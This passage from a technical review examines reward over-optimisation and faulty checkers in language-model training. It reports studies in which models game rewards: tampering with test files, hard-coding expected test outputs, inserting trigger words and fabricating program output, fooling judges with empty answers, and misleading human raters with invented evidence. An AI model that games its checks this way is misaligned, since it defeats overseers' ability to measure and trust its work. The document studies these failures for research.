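| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.00 |

The average proxy reward rises by about 15 in every row with the heavy tail and by about 10 with the light one. With the heavy tail, the policy gets this gain by giving an extremely overrated answer once in ten thousand prompts. The KL penalty would barely increase, and users would almost always see the same answers as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

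The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL divergence are more likely to both grow large, which could still improve true reward. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit.

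Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one of about 1.4 billion parameters and one of 7 billion, by scoring tens of thousands of random and model-written texts. Most sets of scores looked roughly normally distributed, and one was ambiguous. A search for texts with unusually high rewards found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that used the highest-scoring text in 1 percent of its answers would gain less than 0.03 in reward, at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out texts that are easier to exploit.

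Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the falling curves that Gao and colleagues found, though their reward models may have differed from the open ones. Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that the errors depend on true reward, so that answers with a large positive error also tend to be bad. The invented example about length has this property, since the proxy most overrates answers that have become too long.

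Over-optimisation can occur even when a reward model's errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward is normal with variance 1. Answers with true reward between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all other answers have no error. An extremely high proxy reward then almost always comes from a middling answer with a large positive error, because answers with equally high true reward are rarer. As proxy reward rises, the average true reward of these answers seems to approach 1, the top of the noisy range, because answers there need a slightly smaller error to reach the same proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. Either way, true reward levels off while proxy reward keeps rising.

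### Which proxies are safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy could never mislead. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average totals that a policy earns under each reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower true reward.

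One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot always cleans or always skips each room. If the robot can also act at random, this second proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on the proxy and is worth 1, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten earns 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9.

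Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Over all policies that may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them treats all policies as equal. This is because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If a policy can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction, and the two rewards weight them differently, then some small shift raises one total and lowers the other. It does not help to consider only policies that score nearly the best on the proxy. A useful unhackable proxy does exist for a finite list of policies, given a small extra condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds. Language models choose their words by probability, so the finite case offers them little protection.

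A reward model would have to be practically perfect to meet this standard. Skalse and colleagues accept it may be too strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only policies it ranks wrongly are ones training would never reach, and a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose a looser definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They require the proxy to correlate with true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the starting model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states their condition for hackability as

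J_true(π*_proxy) < J_true(π_ref)

so the policy that is best on the proxy has to be worse than the reference policy in truth. The two definitions treat the curves of Gao and colleagues differently. In the best-of-n example, the drop from 1.25 to 1.16 is enough to show that the proxy is hackable in the first sense. A policy at 1.16 is still well above the starting model, so it would not count as hacking in the second sense, though developers would still want to know that they had passed the peak.

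### When the average error is small

Developers usually judge a reward model by its error on held-out comparisons, but a low error doesn't guarantee a good policy. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on one answer in a million, which it overrates by 10 points. Its mean squared error on the starting model's answers is 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001. A policy that always gave the overrated answer would gain 10 points of proxy reward, and its KL divergence from the starting model would be log 1,000,000, or 13.8. A set of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 answers, so there is only an 18 percent chance that it includes the overrated one.

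More generally, a policy with a KL divergence of K can concentrate entirely on answers that made up a share e^(−K) of the starting model's outputs. Finding one of these by random sampling takes about e^K answers, which is a million at K = 13.8 and nearly 500 million at K = 20. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a related 2023 proof by Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail even when that reward converges to the right one. A pessimistic version, which lowers the scores of answers the data provide little information about, succeeds if the comparisons cover enough of the relevant answers.

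### How far a given amount of feedback can go

Aouad and colleagues turn this link between data and distance into a limit on true reward. In their model, the possible answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p, the developers have M comparisons, and the policy's KL divergence is at most K. Its gain Δ over the starting policy then satisfies

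Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The term with K limits how much a policy can gain by moving a given distance. For any t > 0, a standard inequality gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. Setting t = √(2K)/σ minimises the right-hand side and gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The part with M reflects the limited information in the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is only average. At best, the policy picks the highest-reward answer from the 2pM compared ones and one uncompared one, and the expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m).

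| Relevant comparisons pM | log(1 + 2pM) | Most that the data allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.90σ |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.45σ |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 4.94σ |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 5.39σ |

Going from 10,000 relevant comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit by about 11 percent, and the next tenfold increase raises it by 9 percent. Doubling the limit reached with 10,000 comparisons would take about 80 million billion comparisons. The middle column is also the largest KL divergence worth using in this model, because a policy that moves further has no more information to guide it. Developers with ten times as many comparisons can therefore let the policy's KL divergence grow by about 2.3.

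This limit levels off but never falls. Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come within a constant factor of it, but their proof uses an ideal proxy that equals the expected true reward given the comparisons. This proxy gives unfamiliar answers an average score. A fitted reward model may give them a very high score, so scarce data could make the true reward fall instead of levelling off.

To test the predicted shape, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true reward and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached on each of 128 new prompts, using up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They then fitted four curves to the results from ten versions of the smallest proxy. The table gives the share of the variation that each curve explained.

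| Gain grows in proportion to | Variation explained |
| --- | --- |
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. They don't distinguish √(log M) from log M for this proxy, but √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise. The pattern held when random noise changed about a third of the labels. It also held under a second method, which reweighted the sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Nobody in the study updated a policy by reinforcement learning, so it remains open whether the law holds there. Each curve also had two free constants, so the experiment tests the law's shape but not its exact size.

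### When new comparisons change the target

These results partly support the objection that new data may change the target. In both Gao's and Aouad's experiments, more comparisons led to higher true reward. The argument that more data and compute cannot fix a misdirected system therefore applies to longer training against a fixed reward model, where extra steps eventually lowered true reward. It applies less to new comparisons, which can correct the reward model's mistakes, although the improvement slows sharply.

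Where the new comparisons come from should matter as well. Developers can stop partway, collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, and train a new reward model before going on. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for k such rounds, each covering a distance d/k:

R = k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term, βd log k, is the benefit of the fresh comparisons. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, two rounds would raise the gain at d = 4.5 from 1.79 to about 3.0. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which can't hold for very large k. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction. Extra rounds would not reduce any loss already included in α, such as dilution by independent noise.

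In all of these experiments, though, the labels come from the true reward. Even the noisy labels of Aouad and colleagues depend only on the difference in true reward between two answers. The law therefore describes scarce feedback but not biased feedback. Gao and colleagues say their set-up leaves out the gap between what people label and what they want. They give the example of a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

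If raters share a bias B, they compare answers by W = V + B, where V is the true reward, and the limit on gains applies to W instead of V. If B were independent of V, normally distributed and as variable as V, half of any gain in W would be a gain in V, whether the raters made ten thousand comparisons or ten billion.

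## How errors in automatic checkers delay, stall or reverse learning

Automatic checkers avoid some weaknesses of learned reward models, but they still make errors. A unit test can miss a bug and accept a broken program (a false positive). An answer comparison can reject "0.5" because the reference is "1/2" (a false negative). Some of these errors only slow training, while others stop it or make the model worse than it was before training.

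### From rewards to updates

Many algorithms train on the difference between an answer's reward and its group's average. GRPO also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes four answers and only the first is right. An exact checker gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

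| What the checker does | Rewards | Advantages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes no mistakes | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Rejects the right answer | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Accepts one wrong answer as well | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Accepts one wrong answer and rejects the right one | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.58, 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Accepts everything | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Because of the false negative in the second row, the model learns nothing from the group, but no wrong answer is reinforced. The false positive in the third row reinforces a wrong answer as much as the right one. In the last row, all four answers receive full proxy reward although three are wrong, and learning stops because no answer scores better than any other.

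### Random errors and the sign of J

Suppose the checker's mistakes are random. It accepts each wrong answer with probability FPR, the false positive rate, and rejects each right one with probability FNR, the false negative rate. Right answers then earn 1 − FNR on average and wrong ones earn FPR. The difference is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that accepts or rejects answers at random has a J of 0. If J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones.

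Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for GRPO. Let p be the model's chance of answering a problem wrongly, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In their simplest model, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer,

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Every factor except J is always positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. When J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the model learns. When J is zero, p drifts without direction, and when J is below zero, p rises towards 1. As long as J stays positive, noise in the checker changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. In that case, the premise that the best-scoring outputs are unintended is false, and more compute does make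 up for the checker's errors.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming and randomly flipping the verdicts of a set of unit tests. They ran each setting five times, with two passes over about 10,000 problems per run. Before this training, the model solved 12.8 percent of held-out problems.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
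| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row. The collapse in the last row may be partly a side effect of the length limit, because failing models can write answers that exceed it, and these count as wrong whatever they contain. After two passes, the noisy runs were still less accurate than the clean ones, so the experiment does not confirm that both end at the same accuracy. Rad and colleagues take no position on what longer training would do.

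The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives tend to do more damage than false negatives. Their formula suggests that, for random errors, this holds only on problems that the model solves less than half the time. On a problem that it solves 12.8 percent of the time, J/σ is 1.56 when the checker's only fault is rejecting right answers, but 0.68 when its only fault is accepting wrong ones. The two values are equal when the model solves the problem half the time, and above that rate false negatives should do more damage.

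With a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards its starting point, the prediction is that random errors lower the final accuracy as well as the speed of learning. The policy settles where that pull balances the push from the reward, and the push is weaker when J is smaller, so training for longer does not recover the lost accuracy.

### How much random error training tolerates

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors, some of which seem to contradict each other. Lv and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed on 40 percent of questions, and it still reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 75.9 percent when trained with correct rewards. Reversing 40 percent of rewards leaves a J of only 0.2, where J is the share of correct answers rewarded minus the share of wrong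 answers rewarded. When they reversed half of the rewards, which makes J zero, the model learned nothing.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report a similar tolerance for checker errors in programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, sometimes reversing all the test results for a group of answers. When they reversed up to 20 percent of groups, the average share of tests passed stayed within one percentage point of the runs without reversals. It was 2 points lower at 30 percent and fell substantially at 40 percent. These estimates are imprecise because the study used only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting. At the 20 percent rate, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

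Reversing the result of every answer in a group is a mild kind of noise. It turns every advantage A into −A, so if it happens with probability e, the average advantage is (1 − 2e)A, which still has the correct sign when e is below one half. Mistakes on individual answers did more harm. At a 10 percent error rate, Qwen3 8B ended at about 0.88 with either of two kinds of group-wide error, the same as with clean rewards, but at 0.86 when the results of single answers were reversed and 0.85 when the results of single tests were. One reason may be that individual errors penalize correct answers to problems the model has already mastered. If all four answers are right, reversing the whole group leaves every advantage at zero, but wrongly rejecting one answer gives it an advantage of −1.73.

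*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), by Zhu and Kang, reached the opposite conclusion about tolerance for errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were supposed to be. About 16 percent of those supposedly wrong references were right, because the original references were incomplete or the comparison had failed, so entirely wrong references might lower accuracy further.

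Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two results by distinguishing two types of error, which seems right. Reversing the rewards on a question rewards every wrong answer, but those answers differ, so no single mistake is reinforced much. When the reference answer is a mistake the model tends to make, the checker always rewards that mistake and rejects the right answer, so more training on the same references further reinforces the mistake.

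Some results don't match what J would predict, even when errors are random. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30 percent of rewards, although J was 0.4. Conversely, Shao and colleagues found that completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. One proposed explanation is that the training algorithm amplifies useful behaviors Qwen already had. Another is that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data. Given 60 percent of a problem's text, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the apparent tolerance of this kind of training to checker errors may partly be a property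 of Qwen.

### Errors that the model can learn

The errors in these formulas are random. When a checker's errors are systematic, the model can learn to produce or avoid the feature that triggers them, which changes the checker's error rates during training.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with arithmetic, where they could always compute the true reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each run lasted 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 problems per step. A program supplied fresh problems throughout, so repetition of a small dataset cannot explain any of the plateaus. They started with an exact checker and introduced one type of error at a time. The table gives each trained model's accuracy with one attempt at each of 500 new problems. Before training, the models scored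 20.6 and 16.2 percent.

| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

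Systematic false negatives only delayed learning. The models first learned to leave out the formula symbol, then improved about as much as with an exact checker. Even a checker that rejected every right answer in English only caused a delay, although its false negative rate began close to 100 percent. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept answering in English but inserted repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Learning is only delayed if the model can find a way around the error. If a checker rejects every answer to a class of problems, the model gets no information about that class and can only level off.

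Accepting near-misses led to a plateau. The right answer to the sum above is 79.637, so a checker with a 10 percent tolerance would accept anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. By about step 50, nearly all the models' wrong answers fell within the tolerance, and the false positive rate approached 100 percent. Almost every answer in a group then earned a reward of 1, as in the last row of the first table, so the advantages vanished and the models had almost nothing to learn from in the remaining 450 steps.

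The two keywords gave very different results, although the same rule applied to both. With "Certainly", the models began their answers with that word and then did mostly sound arithmetic, so accuracy levelled off well above where it started. With "python", they wrote what looked like a computer program and then made up its output. For the sum above, one such answer gave −33.054. Qwen solved 86 percent of the problems at least once in sixteen attempts before training, and 4 percent afterwards.

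J can't explain this collapse. The "python" checker never rejects a right answer, so its J is 1 − FPR, which cannot be negative, and the formula therefore predicts that accuracy never falls. The formula assumes that training can adjust right and wrong answers independently. However, the first few words of a language model's answer determine the method, before it is clear whether the result will be right. At the start of training, ordinary arithmetic succeeded about one time in five, for an average reward of about 0.2, while answers containing "python" always received a reward of 1. Training therefore favoured writing code, and as the model stopped using ordinary arithmetic, it lost the right answers that method would have produced.

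This checker still gave right answers full reward, so the intended and unintended behaviour earned the same top score, as in CoinRun. The models learned the unintended behaviour because it was easier to reach. Once every answer contained the keyword, they all earned the same reward, so further training could not bring back the intended behaviour.

### Predicting a plateau or a collapse

To predict which features of an answer would cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined the *conditional advantage* of a feature t:

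C(t) = average of A*(y) over the answers y that contain t

A* is the advantage that an exact checker would give. In the earlier group of four, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the three wrong answers has −0.58. If a phrase appears in the right answer and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58)/2, or about 0.58. If the phrase appears only in wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58. A positive value means that the phrase is associated with right answers.

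They estimated this value for phrases of three words or word-pieces, using 10,240 answers from the untrained model, and kept the phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of answers. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a checker that accepted any answer containing that phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
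| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases associated with correct answers spread whether they were common or rare at first, and true reward levelled off. Phrases associated with wrong answers caused a collapse if they were already common. The model trained with "reason step by" kept repeating its instructions without solving the sum. If such a phrase was rare at first, arithmetic usually improved before the phrase could spread, and the checker's error did no visible harm. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" have nearly the same conditional advantage, so their results probably differ because of how often the untrained model used each phrase.

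The same faulty checker can therefore harm one model and not another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, and it improved as if the checker were exact. But accepting near-misses, which had only caused a plateau in the other models, made its accuracy collapse at most of the tolerances tried. Egashira and colleagues repeated the main experiments for 250 steps on OLMo with 32 billion parameters and found the same pattern as in the smaller models.

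The checker's error rate before training was a poor predictor of the model's accuracy afterward. In one test, the checker accepted near-misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, so it made fewer mistakes at the start than a checker that accepted near-misses on both sides. Yet both models ended up less accurate than with the two-sided checker, especially OLMo. With a two-sided tolerance, the model can aim at the right answer and get full reward despite small errors in either direction. A one-sided tolerance seems to push its estimates consistently too high or too low.

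How reliably the error occurs also matters. When the "python" rule applied only 80 percent of the time, training slowed considerably but no longer ended in complete collapse. At 50 percent, the models didn't exploit the rule at all, plausibly because ordinary arithmetic soon succeeded more than half the time and so earned more reward.

### Alternating with an exact checker

Egashira and colleagues also used the exact checker for some of the steps. For errors that cause a plateau, one exact step in ten was enough to turn most of the plateau into a delay. With "python", one exact step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took one in two.

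In most of these runs, the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted nearly everything, which made it harmless because equal rewards produce no update. The models therefore learned only from the exact steps. A 500-step run with one exact step in ten amounts to about 50 steps of useful training, which would explain the slow progress.

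### Error rates of real checkers

Egashira and colleagues chose their errors by hand. The errors of real checkers are less regular, and Gupta and Joshi collect many measurements of them. The first two rows of the table show what Cai and colleagues measured on answers to MATH-500 problems. The third comes from El Mansouri and colleagues, who tested a reward model on examples that included artificially corrupted answers.

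| Checker | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules for comparing answers | 0 | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The judge and the reward model have a similar J, but nearly all the reward model's mistakes are rejections of correct answers, while the judge accepts a third of wrong answers. If the model being trained can learn which wrong answers the judge accepts, the judge is much riskier.

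Rules that compare a model's answer with a reference answer err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Xu and colleagues audited 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5 percent were correct, usually written in an unexpected format, notation or language. Correcting such mistakes raised the average score after training from 51.8 to 54.5 percent, so the false rejections had limited the model's learning but not stopped it. Small details of configuration can greatly change how many correct answers a checker rejects. Four settings of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same set of correct answers, all rewritten versions of the reference answer.

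Unit tests tend to err by accepting incorrect programs, because they cover only some of the ways a program can fail. Rajan (2026) used a language model to search for incorrect fixes to real software bugs. For 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, the search found an incorrect fix that passed the official tests. Tests can also be too strict. Of the replacement tests a language model wrote for such tasks, 61.9 percent rejected even the reference solution.

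Language models used as judges can have triggers like "python". Zhao and colleagues found judges that accept an answer consisting of a single colon, or of an opening phrase with no solution after it. In one of their training runs, the model learned to exploit this, and 94 percent of its outputs became just "Thought Process:". Li and colleagues used a judge that answered yes or no, and five of their ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The other five runs used the same judge without collapsing, so chance affects whether a model finds the trigger during training.

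A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a rough guide to how training will go. Yan and colleagues found that judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved a policy, while those that were at most 81 percent accurate made it worse. In programming experiments by Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B scored 0.87 when trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge, close to the 0.88 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.70 early in training and fell to 0.65, while the reward from the judge kept rising. They did only one training run with each judge. However, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues found that model-based checkers judged a fixed set of mathematics answers more accurately than rule-based checkers, but were easier to exploit and led to worse results after training.

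### Leaky tests that did little harm

Recurring false positives do not always cause a plateau. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python problems under two sets of tests. One was the original set, with about three tests per problem, and the other replaced these with about 105 automatically generated tests. Each version had five runs of 400 steps, with everything else the same. Before seeing any results, Zhang fixed the main comparison and the size of difference that would count as harm.

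The model trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 new problems, all scored with the larger set of tests, it scored 0.20 points lower than the other model (90 percent interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher). Its extra reward therefore did not reflect measurably greater ability, but the false positives did no measurable damage either. Both models had improved by about 2 points since the start of training.

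These errors were systematic, since the same wrong program would pass every time, but unlike the "python" error they had no common trigger. A wrong program that passed three tests on one problem was no help on the next, so the model had no single habit to learn. On the problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, and its answers predicted well which problems would later produce false positives (a rank correlation of 0.80). The share of rewarded programs that were false positives did not grow during training.

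The group-relative advantage also limits the damage. When a group contains both a right program and a wrong one that passes, they get the same advantage, so training does not favour the wrong one over the right one. The risk is greatest in groups where every passing program is wrong, because only wrong programs then get a positive advantage. These made up about 12 percent of the groups with at least one pass.

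One reason may be that the original tests were less faulty than they looked. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the larger set, and could confirm only 48 percent as wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as time limits or defects in the extra tests, so the stricter checker had false negatives of its own. Runs with two other small models, from different developers, gave similar results. However, five runs per version were too few to reliably detect a real loss of less than about 1.5 points, and models of this size may be too weak to find exploits that a stronger model would find.

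## Whether stronger models and longer training make a wrong target worse

*Reward hacking* means getting proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as a leaky test, instead of doing the task. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that it gets worse as models become more capable. A simple score gives many answers the same mark, so a sound proof and a fabricated one may receive equal reward. They say strong optimisation then pushes a model towards whichever answer is easiest to produce.

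This prediction combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that longer training makes a model exploit a flaw more. The second is that a stronger model exploits the same flaw more than a weaker one. The third is that a model starts exploiting the flaw because it has stopped improving at the real task.

All three depend on how well exploitation pays compared with honest work. Suppose a policy uses an exploit for a share w of its answers and works honestly on the rest. The exploit earns a reward of 1 with probability e, and honest work earns it with probability h. In the simplest version of policy training,

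rate of change of log( w / (1 − w) ) = 2w(1 − w)(e − h)

The exploit spreads if e is greater than h, but very slowly while w is close to zero. A longer run gives it more time to spread. A stronger model may have a higher h, a higher e, or both. If progress on the task stalls, h stops rising, and e can overtake it if the exploit keeps improving. The formula is only a rough guide, because real models have more than two strategies, whose success rates change during training.

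### Longer training against the same flaw

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that take images and text. The models had to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. The crudest reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusing. For the true reward, a much larger model compared each answer with the one the trained model had given before reinforcement learning.

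As a 2-billion-parameter model trained, its proxy reward rose while its judged quality fell steadily, ending 0.98 points below where it started on a ten-point scale. The judge classed 42.6 percent of the trained model's outputs as reward hacking. In a second test, which rewarded only the format of answers about charts, the proxy reward grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew by about a tenth.

Yao and colleagues argue that training created new failures as well as leaving old ones in place. Their evidence is that hacking was more common among outputs whose proxy reward had gone up than among all outputs. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because outputs that exploit a reward tend to have a higher reward anyway. The fall in quality compared with the model's own earlier answers is more convincing, although the judge was also a model and may have been biased.

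What a model learned before reinforcement learning can determine whether it finds a flaw in the reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles in which they had to combine numbers to reach a target. Each model could edit both the puzzle file and the test file, so it could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with a file. A separate calculation gave the exact true reward. When trained directly with reinforcement learning, six of the eight models got better at the puzzles and two learned to tamper.

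They then repeated the experiment with an extra stage at the start, in which the models learned from 15,599 worked answers by OpenAI's o4-mini. Khalifa and colleagues had kept every answer that passed the test, and about 1.2 percent of these, fewer than 200, had passed by tampering. The models almost never tampered after this stage. During reinforcement learning, though, tampering took over in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and it accounted for more than 96 percent of their answers in the final evaluation. (For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figure was 85 percent when it sampled its answers at random instead of always choosing the likeliest words.)

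When Khalifa and colleagues removed the tainted examples and ran the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tampering stayed near zero and true reward reached about 0.78. In the simple formula, with the same e and h, an exploit that starts in 1.2 percent of answers reaches half of them about eleven times sooner than one that starts in 0.1 percent, which may explain why a few examples could matter so much. A run that looks safe may therefore have ended before a rare exploit had time to spread.

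Llama-3.1-8B hardly tampered even after training on the same tainted examples. Khalifa and colleagues think its earlier training may explain this. Other Llama models were less resistant. Llama-3.2-3B tampered in about 80 percent of its answers when at least 5 percent of a smaller set of 2,000 training examples involved tampering.

The habit also carried over to ordinary programming problems, where the models couldn't edit the tests. A monitoring model classed as exploits 3 percent of the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers that passed the visible tests before this training, and 38 percent after it. In most of these exploits, Qwen wrote the expected results of the visible tests into its program, which nobody had taught it to do on the puzzles.

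Human evaluators can have exploitable weaknesses too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a correct computer program. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People became 24.1 percentage points more likely to accept wrong answers to the reading questions and 18.3 points more likely to accept incorrect programs. The trained models sometimes supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. More time or better tools might have helped people catch these errors, so the result applies most directly to quick judgements.

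Longer optimisation can also widen the gap without changing a model's parameters. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents repeatedly revised small programs for graphics processors. The agents kept revisions that ran faster in isolation, but the true measure was the speed of a complete workload that used the program. After 10 revisions, the share of tasks with a gain in isolation was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a gain in the complete workload. After 100 revisions, the difference was 57.8 points. The programs did not necessarily get worse in real use, because the difference would also grow if gains in the complete workload stopped early while gains in isolation continued.

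### Stronger models

The main early evidence that stronger learners exploit flaws in their rewards more comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Larger neural networks earned less true reward under five of the nine, and in four of those cases the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

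In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys on average, but the proxy reward was average speed. Smaller neural networks let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car before it could join. Average speed rose because the many cars on the main road no longer had to brake, but the average journey became longer because the stopped car made no progress. A developer who had tested only the smaller neural networks would have had little warning that larger ones would stop the car.

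Pan and colleagues also varied three other aspects of capability, with one test of each.

| Change | Setting | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More training steps | Atari game | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Finer control of acceleration | Traffic | About the same | Fell |
| More testing for infections | Pandemic policy | About the same | Fell slightly |

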